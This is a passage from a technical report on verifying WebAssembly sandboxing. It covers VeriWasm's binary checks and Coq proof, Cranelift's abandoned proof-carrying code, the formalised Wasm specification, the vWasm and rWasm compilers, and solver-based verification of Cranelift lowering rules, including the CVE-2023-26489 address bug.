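        call bar

The first instruction sets the upper half of rax to zero, because eax is the lower half of rax and any write to eax on x86-64 clears the upper half. If rax held the host address 0x00007FFF12345678, it now holds 0x12345678. VeriWasm marks rax as below $2^{32}$.

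The second instruction loads from the sum of rdi, rax and the constant 0x48. rdi holds the start of linear memory, and rax and the constant are both below $2^{32}$, so the address is less than 8 GiB past the start. Lucet gives each guest 4 GiB of usable addresses followed by a 4 GiB guard region, so VeriWasm accepts the load. At the call, VeriWasm confirms that rdi still holds the start of linear memory, because its analysis of bar assumes this.

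Without the first instruction, rax would be unknown and VeriWasm would reject the load. The truncation could also come fifty instructions earlier, in a different block, as long as nothing on any path from there to the load changes rax. A checker that looks only for adjacent pairs of instructions would reject such code.

After a call, VeriWasm treats every register as unknown, even those the called function is supposed to restore. The caller must then truncate its index again or reload a saved value from the stack, where VeriWasm also tracks values. VeriWasm does not track values through linear memory and does not need to, because Lucet's optimiser doesn't either.

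### The stack, globals and calls

Values saved on the stack are trustworthy only if other functions cannot overwrite them. Lucet moves the stack pointer by constant amounts and accesses the stack at constant offsets from it, so VeriWasm can calculate where each access lands. Let $g$ be the change in the stack pointer since the function began, which is negative because the stack grows downwards, and let $c$ be the offset in the instruction. For an ordinary function the conditions are

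$$-4096 < g + c < 0 \text{ for writes}, \qquad -4096 < g + c < 8192 \text{ for reads.}$$

For example, a function that pushes one register and then reserves 16 bytes has $g = -24$. A write at offset 8 gives $-16$, the position of one of its local variables. A write at offset 24 gives 0, the position of the return address, so VeriWasm rejects it. A read at offset 32 gives 8 and passes, because a function may read the arguments its caller left there.

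Guard regions of 4 KiB and 8 KiB at the two ends of the stack catch accesses that run past it. A function with more than 4 KiB of local variables must first call a routine that traps if the stack has no room for them. MiSFIT lacked such a rule, which let McCamant and Morrisett's program move its stack pointer out of the sandbox.

Globals are simpler to check. Lucet keeps a pointer to them 16 bytes before the start of linear memory. VeriWasm checks that the code loads the pointer from there and adds only constants smaller than the size of the globals region.

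An indirect call in Wasm picks a function from a table by its index. VeriWasm requires the code to compare the index with the table's size, calculate the entry's position, load the function's address from there and call the function. It also checks that the table is in read-only memory and that every address in it is the start of a checked function.

Lucet's optimiser often calculates the entry's position before it checks the index. This is safe as long as the load comes after both steps, but early versions of VeriWasm rejected it. Johnson and colleagues added a description for a position that is valid only if a particular index passes its check. When the code later checks that index, VeriWasm marks the position as valid.

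VeriWasm does not check that the caller and the called function agree on argument types, although Wasm requires this check. A mismatch could make the guest run incorrectly but not escape the sandbox, because the called function must still truncate any index before using it.

Finally, the stack pointer must have the same value at every return as it had when the function began, so that it points to the return address, which the write rule protects.

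Together, these local checks establish isolation. If a function begins with rdi pointing to the start of linear memory, every access it makes before its first call is within bounds. The call goes to the start of another checked function, with rdi set correctly, so the same reasoning applies there. When that function returns, it returns to the right place and leaves the caller's saved values intact, so the analysis of the caller still holds.

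### What the Coq proof covers

Johnson and colleagues turned this argument into a Coq proof about a small language of their own called w64. It has 19 instructions, with separate ones for reading linear memory, the stack and globals. They left the effect of every unsafe step undefined, so a program that breaks isolation gets stuck and cannot take another step. For any program $p$ and any function $f$ in it, they proved

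$$\text{verify}(p) = \text{safe} \;\wedge\; \text{start}(f) \to^{*} s \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists s'.\; s \to s'$$

Here $\to$ is one step of execution and $\to^{*}$ is any number of steps. If the checker accepts the program, every state $s$ that the program can reach has a next state, so the program never gets stuck. The definitions and proof come to about 1,800 lines of Coq, of which 500 are proof.

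The work exposed four missing checks in early versions of VeriWasm, each of which made the checker unsound. For example, VeriWasm had not checked that the rdi register was correct at calls or that functions restored registers.

But w64 is much more abstract than machine code. The theorem does not cover the disassembler, the construction of the control-flow graph or the translation from x86-64 into w64, whereas RockSalt's proof started from the bytes of the machine code. A single w64 instruction stands for the whole check before an indirect call, which takes about eight instructions in x86-64, and the proof assumes that VeriWasm has recognised those instructions correctly in whatever order the optimiser left them. The working checker is a separate program of about 3,000 lines of Rust, and no proof connects it to the Coq version.

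The proof also does not cover the runtime that sets up memory and handles system calls. Johnson later worked on WaVe, a verified runtime, to address this.

### Faulty modules and production binaries

Johnson and colleagues tested VeriWasm on 11 known bugs from Native Client, MiSFIT, PittSFIeld and Lucet, adapting some of them because Lucet protects function pointers differently from Native Client. The bugs included MiSFIT's stack bug, Lucet's misplaced table load, and a mistake in PittSFIeld's checker that let code jump through a register checked only for memory access. VeriWasm rejected all 11. The researchers also compiled more than 22 million randomly generated programs with Lucet, and VeriWasm found no new bugs in the compiler.

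To test for false alarms, the researchers ran VeriWasm on 119 binaries that they expected to be safe: 103 programs from Fastly's production cloud, the two Firefox libraries, 13 standard benchmarks and Lucet's own benchmark module. VeriWasm accepted all of them. However, the researchers had already fixed false alarms exposed by the random programs, such as those over reordered call checks. The result therefore shows that VeriWasm fits the version of Lucet they tuned it for.

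| Binaries | Functions | Time to check a binary |
|---|---|---|
| libogg (Firefox) | 270 | 0.12 s |
| libgraphite (Firefox) | 674 | 7.89 s |
| 103 Fastly programs | median 621 | median 1.85 s, longest 183.7 s |
| Lucet's benchmark module | 124 | 78 s |

VeriWasm checks most functions in almost no time. The average in libgraphite was 0.01 seconds, but a single function accounted for 7.61 of the library's 7.89 seconds. In Lucet's benchmark module, one function with a 4,096-case switch took 71 seconds. Across all the binaries, VeriWasm spent 75% of its time building graphs and resolving jumps, and 3% on the heap and stack.

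These speeds were a large improvement on the October 2020 version, which took a median of six and a half minutes per Fastly program. They were fast enough for nightly builds but too slow for engines that compile a program while the user waits.

### Adoption into a compiler that was ending

According to Johnson's *Research Statement*, the researchers and Fastly deployed VeriWasm on Fastly's cloud to check client code. The Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Lucet and Wasmtime, then adopted it, and developers built it into Lucet in 2021. The published VeriWasm library checks heap and stack accesses one function at a time and takes the positions of each function's blocks as input. A compiler already has those positions, so using them avoids the slow recovery of control flow, but the compiler must then be trusted to supply them correctly.

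Lucet's developers began moving to Wasmtime in mid-2020, before the VeriWasm paper appeared, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Lucet* page, where the Alliance tells all remaining users to switch too. The Alliance archived Lucet on March 24, 2022. Firefox now uses another compiler, wasm2c, for its sandboxed libraries.

Chris Fallin, a Cranelift developer, spent several weeks in early 2023 trying to make VeriWasm work with Wasmtime. He concluded in Wasmtime issue 6090 that this would require a new tool.

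Part of the problem was that Wasmtime handles memory differently from Lucet. Lucet gave every function a pointer to the guest's only linear memory and relied on guard regions. Wasmtime passes a pointer to a runtime structure, from which the code loads the address and, if necessary, the length of whichever memory it needs. Cranelift had also become better at folding arithmetic into memory accesses, so addresses no longer had the simple form that VeriWasm looked for.

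Fallin gives this code for a four-byte load without guard regions, shown here in the same notation as above:

        mov   r8d, edx          ; index, truncated to 32 bits
        mov   rax, r8
        add   rax, 4            ; end of the access
        jae   continue
        ud2                     ; trap if the addition overflowed
    continue:
        mov   rdx, [rdi + 0x58] ; length of the memory
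        xor   rcx, rcx          ; zero
        add   r8, [rdi + 0x50]  ; add the start of the memory
        cmp   rax, rdx
        cmova r8, rcx           ; if out of bounds, use address zero
        mov   eax, [r8]

Cranelift replaces the address of an out-of-bounds load with zero, so the load faults. It does this without a conditional jump, to defend against Spectre attacks, which exploit the way a processor predicts which way a jump will go and executes instructions before the prediction is confirmed.

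To accept the last instruction, a checker must establish that rax and r8 came from the same index, that the 4 matches the width of the load, and that rdx and the value added to r8 describe the same memory. A bound such as "below $2^{32}$" is far too imprecise to establish this. Fallin built a prototype that tracked whole formulas for each register, but abandoned it.

Another developer, Martin Fink, had independently built a similar checker. It handled memories with and without guard regions, and it could detect any reintroduction of a 2023 Cranelift bug that had let guests reach about 34 GB past the start of their memory. Fink agreed that the approach was complex and would not scale well.

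### Carrying facts through Cranelift

Much of this work reconstructs information that the compiler once had. When Wasmtime first translates a Wasm load, it can identify which value is the index and which memory the load may access. Fallin proposed attaching these facts to the values in Cranelift's intermediate language, carrying them through compilation and checking them against the resulting machine instructions. He called this proof-carrying code, after an older idea in which a supplier sends a proof of safety along with a program.

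For a load from a memory with a guard region, Wasmtime annotates the index with the fact that it is at most $2^{32}-1$ and the base pointer with the fact that it is the start of the region. After Cranelift has chosen machine instructions, the checker confirms that the instruction adding these values produces a pointer at most $2^{32}-1$ bytes into the region. If a faulty lowering rule had multiplied the index by eight, the checker could not confirm this bound, and compilation would stop with an error.

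Each step requires only a simple check, so the method is fast. Fallin (2023), in *PCC: support x86-64*, compiled the SpiderMonkey JavaScript engine with and without the checks and found that they added about 1% to compile time. The checks were meant to catch the kind of miscompilation that had already caused several sandbox escapes in Wasmtime.

The method leaves more unchecked than VeriWasm does. It relies on Wasmtime to describe its memory layout correctly, and it checks the code before register allocation, the stage that assigns values to physical registers and moves some values to the stack. The 2021 Cranelift bug at Fastly arose in that stage and turned a saved index negative when the code reloaded it. Cranelift has a separate checker for register allocation, but Fallin found that turning it on as well made compilation 68% slower, and recommended reserving it for testing.

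### Two and a half years in the code

In November 2023, another *PCC* pull request by Fallin extended the checks to every method Wasmtime used to keep heap accesses in bounds on x86-64 and ARM64, and closed issue 6090. The tests covered loads of several widths with a few offsets. The checks supported only 32-bit memories and did not cover accesses to Wasm's tables.

The work got no further. *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm* (Fallin, 2025), a keynote abstract, still described it as work in progress with an unsolved challenge. In February 2026, a user reported in *PCC regression notification* (joell, 2026) that a program compiled with the checks under Wasmtime 37 but failed under version 38 because the checker had no rule for one of the instructions. The checker failed safely by rejecting code it could not analyse, but the feature was unusable for that program.

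Wasmtime's automatic tests did not run the checks, so nobody noticed the problem before release. The documentation still described the checks as suitable for production, a description Fallin acknowledged was "aspirational". He had written the feature in his spare time and went on parental leave just before he could add it to the tests. By the time he returned, the developers had other priorities.

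Fallin (2026), in *PCC: remove proof-carrying code*, proposed deleting proof-carrying code from Wasmtime, and the change went into the main code on March 31, 2026. He wrote that the checks had basically worked for fixed, guarded memories but never for memories that need explicit bounds checks, which was a more modest assessment than his in 2023. The later assessment is more credible because the 2023 pull request claimed only theoretical completeness and deferred further testing. Wasmtime's older 36.0 series still includes the feature's tests.

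Fallin still believes the method can work, and says a new version should handle every memory configuration before it is merged into the main code. Nine days after the checks were removed, *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories*, from the Bytecode Alliance, disclosed a sandbox escape through a miscompiled heap access in Cranelift's ARM64 code, the kind of error the checks were meant to catch. The checks had always been optional, so removing them did not expose users who had never turned them on.

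## Can a compiler be proved to produce only sandboxed code?

VeriWasm did not catch the 2021 Cranelift bug that turned a saved index negative. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) reports, citing correspondence with VeriWasm's developers, that the tool's specification handled signed numbers incorrectly. A checker has to handle whatever code an independent compiler produces, whereas researchers who prove that a compiler confines every guest can choose which instructions it emits and model only those.

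Wasm's own rules need checking too, because a perfect compiler for a flawed language would faithfully reproduce the flaw.

### Is the language itself sound?

The Wasm specification defines execution as a series of small steps. The rule for adding 32-bit integers, for example, replaces the top two values on a stack with their sum. If the stack holds only one value, no rule applies and the program is stuck. A real engine might keep running and use whatever data lies beneath that value, so the type checker must reject such programs before they run.

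A type system is sound if it has two properties. Write $\vdash s : t$ for "the program state $s$ is well typed and will produce results of type $t$", and $s \to s'$ for one step of execution:

$$\text{Preservation:}\quad \vdash s : t \;\wedge\; s \to s' \;\Rightarrow\; \vdash s' : t$$

$$\text{Progress:}\quad \vdash s : t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{finished}(s) \,\vee\, \text{trapped}(s) \,\vee\, \exists s'.\; s \to s'$$

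A program that passes the type checker can therefore never get stuck. No rule lets a load or store reach anything except the program's linear memory, so the program stays confined as long as the engine follows the rules.

Wasm's designers stated both properties in 2017 but published no proof. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, gave the first one, about 11,000 lines of Isabelle, of which some 700 restate the specification. His attempts to complete the proof exposed errors in the draft:

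- A trap, such as the one caused by an out-of-bounds access, should pass outwards through every enclosing block and end the program. Under the draft rules it could get stuck on the way.
- The type rules accepted a return instruction outside any function call.
- The draft listed conditions that host functions must respect, but a host function could respect all of them and still crash a well-typed guest.

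The revised specification corrects all three mistakes and includes an entirely rewritten part on host functions. Watt also ran random programs through his interpreter and several major engines, and found no errors in the engines. This is weak evidence that the engines had avoided the draft's mistakes, because he generated the tests by compiling C, and a C compiler would not normally emit a return outside a function.

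The official standard, Wasm 1.0, followed in 2019. In *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, Watt, Rao and colleagues proved the standard sound twice, in WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq. Their version of preservation also shows that no step removes an existing memory, function or global variable or changes its type.

The two developments cover different parts of the standard. WasmCert-Isabelle includes a verified procedure for instantiation, the phase that creates a module's memory and variables and connects its imports. This took some work because the standard's definition is circular. The starting values of global variables depend on the state that instantiation produces, and that state depends on those values. The interpreter passed the official suite of about 17,810 tests, using unverified OCaml code to decode the bytes and do the arithmetic. WasmCert-Coq also defines decoding and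 arithmetic, but Watt and colleagues had not yet proved its instantiation procedure correct or run the full test suite on it.

These theorems are about the specification. If Cranelift miscompiles a load, the guest can escape even though every theorem remains true.

### A verified interpreter for testing compilers

A verified interpreter can still help find such miscompilations. A fuzzer generates random Wasm programs and runs each one in both the engine and the interpreter. When the results differ and the interpreter follows the specification, the engine must be wrong.

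Wasmtime's developers had found the official reference interpreter too slow for this job. In February 2022 Watt, posting as conrad-watt (2022), in *wasmtime / PR #3797 Agenda item 03-17*, proposed using a faster version whose core Isabelle had generated from his formal definitions. Its successor, WasmRef-Isabelle, comes with a proof that it agrees with the earlier verified interpreter, and the Bytecode Alliance adopted it for testing. Trela, who completed part of the proof in a few months as a fourth-year student, compared three interpreters in this role:

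| Interpreter | Tests completed | Slowest test |
|---|---|---|
| Official reference interpreter | 1,900,091 | 48 s |
| WasmRef-Isabelle | 2,740,908 | under 1 s |
| Wasmi (unverified) | 2,793,736 | under 1 s |

WasmRef completed 98% as many tests as Wasmi, so using a verified interpreter barely slows the fuzzer. The proof makes the expected answers trustworthy, but a miscompilation still goes unnoticed until a random program triggers it. The comparison also leaves out parts of the language that Wasmtime supports. For example, Wasmtime's *diff_spec.rs*, which sets up the comparison, limits each test program to one linear memory.

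### Masking before a verified back end

Researchers first proved an SFI compiler correct for C, using CompCert. CompCert translates C through a series of intermediate languages, and its Coq proof covers the translation down to assembly code. In *Portable Software Fault Isolation* (2014), Kroll, Stewart and Appel inserted the masking midway through this process, in Cminor, the last of CompCert's languages that does not depend on the processor. The stages after Cminor form the compiler's back end.

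Their method relies on CompCert's correctness theorem. For a Cminor program $p$,

$$\text{Safe}(p) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Behaviours}(\text{compile}(p)) \subseteq \text{Behaviours}(p)$$

A program is safe if it never gets stuck. A behaviour records only calls to outside functions, but the theorem still limits memory access because of how CompCert models memory. Memory is a collection of separate blocks, and an address consists of a block and an offset. A program that accesses anything outside an allocated block gets stuck, in assembly as well as in Cminor. Kroll and his co-authors made the whole sandbox one block and redirected every allocation into it. The compiler adds only its own stack frames, and the compiled code of a safe program never gets stuck, so that code can access only the sandbox and those frames.

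The same argument applies to every processor that CompCert supports, which were then PowerPC, ARM and 32-bit x86. Kroll and colleagues contrast this with RockSalt, whose long Coq development covers only x86. Each processor still needs its own implementation of the mask and a small runtime.

### The trouble with undefined behaviour

CompCert's theorem does not cover programs that perform undefined operations. The C standard leaves many operations undefined, including division by zero, shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places and reading an uninitialised variable. If a program performs any of these, the compiled code may do anything, including leave the sandbox. An attacker will include such operations on purpose, so the SFI transformation has to give every possible program a defined meaning.

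Kroll and colleagues' compiler gives each variable a starting value and replaces a division `a / b` with `(b != 0) ? a / b : 0`. The zero is arbitrary because a correct program never divides by zero, and the compiler only has to keep an incorrect one confined. The compiler also moves local variables into the sandbox if the program uses their addresses, so a guest that overruns a local array cannot overwrite a return address.

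Masking, which is meant to confine the program, is harder to define because C does not define bitwise operations on pointers, and in CompCert a pointer is a block and an offset, with no bits to clear. A masking operation written directly in Cminor would therefore make the program's behaviour undefined.

Kroll and colleagues avoided this by treating the mask as an external function and assuming that it always returns an address in the sandbox. They proved in Coq that the transformed Cminor program accesses only permitted memory. They proved only on paper that the program never gets stuck and that the guarantee also holds for the assembly code. The prototype did not support function pointers. It slowed programs by an average of 21.7% on x86 and 16.8% on ARM compared with ordinary CompCert. These measurements used a stand-in for the mask that took as much time but did not confine memory accesses.

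Besson and others later completed the proof in CompCertSfi, another modified version of CompCert. Their solution was to stop the guest from holding pointers at all. The compiler turns every address in the program into an ordinary integer and makes a real pointer only at the moment of access. For a sandbox of $2^k$ bytes whose address is a multiple of $2^k$, an access to the integer address $A$ becomes an access to

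$$\text{base} + \bigl(A \;\text{AND}\; (2^k - 1)\bigr)$$

where base is a genuine pointer to the start of the sandbox. The result is the same address that the masking of 1993 would give, but C now defines each operation: AND acts on an integer, and the addition moves a pointer within its own block. For wider accesses the mask also clears the lowest bits, because C requires an eight-byte value, for instance, to start at a multiple of eight.

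The compiler also turns function pointers into integers. It builds a table for each function type, pads the table to a power of two and masks the index, so an indirect call always reaches a function of the right type. The tables are outside the sandbox, so the policy must allow reads from certain read-only memory.

With these changes, the Coq proof covers compilation from the masked Cminor program to the assembly code. The developers also ported the game Quake, which ran without noticeable slowdown. In their other tests, masking slowed all but two programs by less than 25% compared with ordinary CompCert. The largest slowdown was 82%, for a program that spends most of its time accessing memory.

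Neither compiler produces anything that a user can check afterwards, so the user must compile the guest or trust whoever did. That is awkward for C programs, which suppliers often distribute already compiled. It is less of a problem for Wasm, because the host normally compiles the guest's bytecode itself.

### vWasm: masking last

Bosamiya, Lim and Parno applied the idea to Wasm in vWasm, a compiler written in F* that produces x86-64 assembly. vWasm adds the masks at the end of compilation, so almost nothing that follows could break them. Kroll and colleagues added them in CompCert's front end, which means every later stage needs a proof that it does not break them.

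The compiler has three parts:

- The front end reads the Wasm program, assigns values to registers, optimises a little and produces code in an intermediate language close to assembly. Bosamiya and colleagues proved nothing about it, and the sandbox does not depend on it.
- The sandboxing pass adds masks and checks. The proof covers this part.
- The printer writes each instruction out as text for an assembler. Nobody has proved it correct, so users must trust it, but it translates almost line by line.

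The pass masks the index with AND for most accesses to linear memory, and uses a comparison and a branch where AND won't work. Masking departs from the Wasm standard, which requires an out-of-bounds access to trap. In vWasm, a masked out-of-bounds access instead reaches another part of the guest's own memory, and the guest continues, possibly with wrong results.

### The safety theorem

The proof uses a model of the part of x86-64 that vWasm emits. A machine state in the model consists of registers, memory, a stack, the current position in the code and a flag named ok. The flag has the value AllOk until something invalid happens, such as an access to memory that does not belong to the guest. Let $c$ be the code from the front end, $c'$ the output of the sandboxing pass and $s$ the initial state. If the pass succeeds, the theorem guarantees

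$$\forall n.\;\; \text{ok}\bigl(\text{run}(n, c', s)\bigr) = \text{AllOk}$$

where run executes $n$ instructions of $c'$ from $s$. The theorem requires $s$ to be valid, the sandbox to be of reasonable size and execution to begin at a position in the code. It makes no assumption that the guest behaves well. Because it holds for every $n$, it also covers guests that never stop.

The central step is to group each risky instruction with the instructions that make it safe. A mask and the load after it might form one group. Bosamiya and colleagues first proved that execution can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end, so no jump can skip the mask. This took the most effort for indirect calls, jump tables and function returns. They then proved that a group that starts in an AllOk state also ends in one, and the theorem follows by chaining groups together.

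They first used a semantics that relates a whole run to its result instead of following each instruction, but found the proofs convoluted. They also found it easier to replace Wasm's loops and blocks with plain jumps early and reason about those. Structured control flow usually simplifies a proof, but Wasm has many such constructs, and each needed its own case.

Bosamiya and colleagues report in a USENIX article that the proof of the theorem takes up about 3,500 of vWasm's roughly 15,000 lines of F*. The project took about two person-years, most of which went into writing proofs and finding out why F* rejected them. Based on the times they list for each component, F* checks everything in less than 14 minutes.

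### Safe is not the same as correct

The theorem does not relate the compiled program to the original, so a compiler that turned every guest into the same endless loop would satisfy it. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, guarantees that a safe program keeps its meaning, but it guarantees nothing about an unsafe one.

Bosamiya and colleagues tested correctness separately, using random programs that check their own arithmetic. The tests exposed more than 15 bugs in vWasm that could produce wrong results. None of them could break the sandbox, as expected from the theorem, since bugs in the unproved front end should never let a guest escape.

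Leaving out correctness also makes the theorem easier to trust. A correctness theorem has to include a definition of Wasm, and mistakes in that definition, like those Watt found, can weaken the guarantee. vWasm's theorem covers only x86-64 code. Its trusted computing base includes the x86-64 model and the printer (about 3,500 lines together), the statement of the theorem, the assembler, F*, the Z3 solver that F* relies on, and OCaml, in which the compiler runs. The runtime must also set up memory as the theorem assumes. RockSalt's proof went a level lower, to the bytes that the processor executes.

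Proving a compiler correct could in principle also prove that its output is sandboxed. Wasm leaves almost no behaviour undefined, so a compiler proved to preserve the meaning of every Wasm program would also preserve its confinement. The proof would have to cover the whole compiler, including each optimisation.

### rWasm: borrowing Rust's type checker

The same researchers built a second compiler, rWasm, in one person-month without writing formal proofs. It translates Wasm into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects programs that could access memory they do not own. Rust lets programmers bypass this restriction in sections marked `unsafe`. The code rWasm produces contains no such sections, and a declaration at the top makes the Rust compiler reject any.

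Each position on Wasm's stack becomes a Rust variable. Wasm code that adds two local variables turns into something like this, with the type tags left out:

    slot0 = local0;
    slot1 = local1;
    slot0 = slot0 + slot1;

Linear memory becomes a `Vec<u8>`, Rust's resizable array of bytes. Rust compares every index with the array's length and stops the program if the index is too large. The guest becomes a single Rust object that holds its memory and global variables, and Wasm's loops become labeled Rust loops.

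The generated Rust is clumsy, but the Rust compiler optimises it well. Bosamiya and colleagues give the example of a Wasm loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to $a$. The final machine code contains no loop, because the compiler replaced it with the formula $a(a+1)/2$.

A bug in rWasm results in Rust code that either fails to compile or computes the wrong answer within its own memory, so users don't need to trust rWasm for isolation. The translator wasm2c, which Firefox uses, works in a similar way but produces C, and a C compiler will compile a memory access that has no bounds check.

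### The two compilers compared

Bosamiya and colleagues ran both compilers on PolyBench-C, a set of thirty numerical programs. For comparison, they ran three other ahead-of-time compilers (wasm2c, WAMR and WAVM), two engines that compile as the program starts (Wasmer and Wasmtime) and two interpreters. They also converted images using libraries in separate sandboxes.

| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
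| PolyBench-C speed | 2 to 3 times faster than interpreters, 3.5 to 7.5 times slower than other compilers | 3% slower than wasm2c, 26% slower than Wasmtime, about half the speed of WAVM |
| Image conversion | 3.8 times the native time | 1.3 times the native time |
| Average compile time | 16 s | 137 s |
| Lines of code and proof | about 14,800 | about 3,700 |
| Development | two person-years | one person-month |
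| Processors | x86-64 | any that Rust supports |
| Trusted for isolation | x86-64 model, printer, assembler, F*, Z3, OCaml | Rust compiler and the library behind `Vec` |

The averages hide large differences between programs. On some of the longer benchmarks, rWasm was more than twice as fast as WAVM.

vWasm is slow almost entirely because of its simple front end. Turning off the sandboxing pass, which adds the masks, changed its running time by only 0.2%. A better front end would need no new proofs, but masking would then probably add more than 0.2%, since it would take up a larger share of the faster code's running time.

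Bounds checks were also faster than SFI designers have usually assumed. For reads from a fixed-size array, comparing the index with the length took about as long as masking it. For a resizable array, the comparison was three times faster than masking on an AMD processor and only slightly slower on an Intel one.

The main drawback of masking last in vWasm is reduced portability. Its theorem is about x86-64 instructions, so an ARM version would need a new machine model and some new proofs. Bosamiya and colleagues expect this to be manageable, because most of their proofs depend only on which memory an instruction may access. rWasm needs no extra work to run on a new processor once Rust supports it. Compile time is a more serious drawback for rWasm, because the Rust compiler takes up 98.5% of those 137 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a host that compiles a plugin once, but not for a browser.

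### How provable is "provably safe"?

The title of the 2022 paper describes both compilers as provably safe, but the section on rWasm describes its safety as "informally" proven. F* has checked a theorem about assembly code for vWasm. The paper supports rWasm with a short argument that the guest cannot escape if the Rust compiler turns every program without `unsafe` into memory-safe machine code, which is a large assumption.

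Nobody has proved that premise. Bosamiya and colleagues describe safe Rust as battle-tested "even if not (yet) proven" and mention early work on formalising the language, such as RustBelt. But a proof that Rust's type rules are sound would not cover the compiler, which generates machine code through LLVM. The library that implements `Vec` also has to be correct, and it contains `unsafe` code.

Their main evidence is that companies use Rust widely and that its developers treat any hole in the type system as a security flaw, even if nobody can exploit it. This is good evidence for ordinary programs, whose authors want them to work, but a sandbox has to withstand guests whose authors are looking for compiler bugs. An attacker who writes the Wasm also largely determines the Rust that rWasm generates. Kroll and colleagues raised the same objection to running LLVM on untrusted code in Google's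 Portable Native Client, noting that developers of large optimising compilers do not usually expect malicious input.

A single error in the Rust compiler could be enough to break the sandbox. The compiler deletes bounds checks that it classifies as redundant, and if it wrongly deletes one, rWasm's array has no guard region after it to stop an out-of-bounds access. A similar optimiser error caused Lucet's misplaced table load.

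rWasm is provably safe only if the Rust compiler is correct, and that compiler is far larger than Cranelift. It improves on wasm2c because users no longer have to trust the translator. vWasm has the stronger claim because, apart from widely used tools such as Z3 and the assembler, the code its users must trust is small enough for one person to read. Production engines have adopted neither approach. For Cranelift, researchers have instead built Crocus and Arrival, which check its lowering rules with a solver.

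## How much of the production compiler Cranelift has been verified?

The proofs about Wasmtime's code generator, Cranelift, cover only one stage of the compiler, instruction selection, and ARM64 is the only target for which they cover most of that stage. The Bytecode Alliance's April 2026 statement on Wasmtime suggests wider coverage, since it lists among the project's security practices that Cranelift "has been formally verified".

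Overlapping groups of academics and Cranelift developers did this work. VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues presented Crocus, which checks lowering rules one at a time, in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* (2024). McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues presented its successor, Arrival, which checks whole chains of rules, in *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (2025).

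### From Wasm to machine code

The Bytecode Alliance's *Cranelift* page gives four processor families that the compiler supports: x86-64, ARM64, IBM's s390x and RISC-V. A Wasm program passes through five stages on its way to any of them:

1. Wasmtime translates the bytecode into CLIF, Cranelift's intermediate language, and adds the bounds checks and address arithmetic that confine the guest.
2. The "mid-end" simplifies the CLIF code in ways that don't depend on the processor.
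3. Instruction selection replaces CLIF operations with machine instructions.
4. Register allocation assigns real registers and stack slots. Until this point the instructions use virtual registers, of which there can be any number, as *A primer on code generation in Cranelift* (2021) explains.
5. The assembler writes out the bytes.

Instruction selection is error-prone because CLIF and the processor differ in many small ways. CLIF has 8-bit integers, for example, while ARM64 does its arithmetic on 32 or 64 bits. The compiler also tries to combine several CLIF operations, such as a multiplication and an addition, into one instruction, which must produce the same result as the separate operations.

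### A lowering rule in plain words

Cranelift's developers once wrote this stage by hand as deeply nested Rust code. They now write it as rules in ISLE, a small language made for the purpose, and a tool translates the rules into Rust. This is the ARM64 rule for the absolute value of a 64-bit integer:

    (rule 2 (lower (has_type $I64 (iabs x)))
            (abs (OperandSize.Size64) x))

The upper line is a pattern and the lower line is its replacement. The rule lowers the absolute value of x, where x is a 64-bit integer, to abs at its 64-bit size. The number 2 is a priority, which determines which rule applies when more than one matches.

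No ARM64 instruction corresponds to this abs. It is a helper with a rule of its own, which replaces it with a comparison and a conditional negation, and further rules turn those into machine instructions. The result looks like this:

    cmp   x1, 0
    csneg x0, x1, x1, gt

The comparison subtracts zero from x1 and keeps only the flags, which are single bits that record facts about the result, such as whether it was zero or overflowed. The next instruction copies x1 if it is greater than zero and negates it otherwise, so −5 becomes 5.

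A separate rule for integers of 32 bits or fewer uses the same helper but first extends x with copies of its sign bit. An 8-bit −5 is 11111011, and if the bits above those were zeros, the value would count as 251 in a 32-bit comparison and stay unchanged.

### Turning a rule into a question for the solver

The solver needs a specification of what each term means, so developers using Crocus write a short one next to the term's definition. For example, the specification for CLIF's addition defines the result as the sum of the two inputs. A specification can also include a condition that must hold wherever a rule uses the term in its replacement.

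Cranelift keeps a value of $w$ bits in the lowest $w$ bits of a 64-bit register and promises nothing about the rest, so only those bits have to agree. For a rule with inputs $v$, Crocus must establish

$$\forall v.\;\; \text{Match}(v) \Rightarrow \bigl(\text{clif}(v) = \text{low}_w(\text{machine}(v)) \,\wedge\, \text{Req}(v)\bigr)$$

Here Match means that the rule applies, clif is the value that the CLIF operation should produce, machine is the content of the register after the machine instructions have run, and Req is the combined conditions required by terms in the replacement. Crocus uses the solver to search for an input where the rule applies but the conclusion is false. Testing could never rule out such an input, because two 64-bit inputs have $2^{128}$ combinations.

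As an example of the kind of mistake this finds, VanHattum and colleagues give a rule that lowers every right rotation to ARM64's 64-bit rotate instruction. A right rotation shifts bits to the right and puts those that fall off back on the left. Rotating the 8-bit value 00000001 by one place should give 10000000. In a 64-bit register, the bit moves to the top of the register instead, leaving the lowest eight bits all zero. Cranelift's actual rule for narrow values builds the rotation from two shifts.

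Crocus repeats the query for each width that a rule accepts. It first checks that at least one input matches. An "if … then" formula is true whenever nothing satisfies the "if", so without this check a contradictory specification would make any rule pass.

An optional, stricter version of this check requires two different matching inputs. It exposed three ARM64 rules that almost never applied. One of them should have turned the subtraction of a small negative constant into the addition of a positive one, but Cranelift widened the constant with zeros before negating it. As a result, for integers narrower than 64 bits, the rule matched only the constant zero. The rules never produced wrong code, but the intended optimisation didn't happen.

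### The rule behind CVE-2023-26489

Until March 2023, Cranelift's x86-64 rules contained the mistake described at the start of this report, where a compiler swaps a shift and a widening. For a guest that loads from x shifted left by three places, the most that an x86-64 load can shift, the correct address and the one that Cranelift's code computed were

$$\text{base} + \text{widen}(x \ll 3) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{base} + (\text{widen}(x) \ll 3)$$

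In the correct version, bits that move past the 32nd place disappear. In the other they survive and become part of the address.

The vulnerability database entry OSV's *GHSA-ff4p-7xrq-q5r8* (2023) rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 and explains that addresses could be 35 bits long instead of Wasm's 33. The entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023), works out the furthest a guest could reach from the start of its memory:

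$$(2^{32}-1)\times 8 + (2^{31}-4) = 36{,}507{,}222{,}004 \text{ bytes}$$

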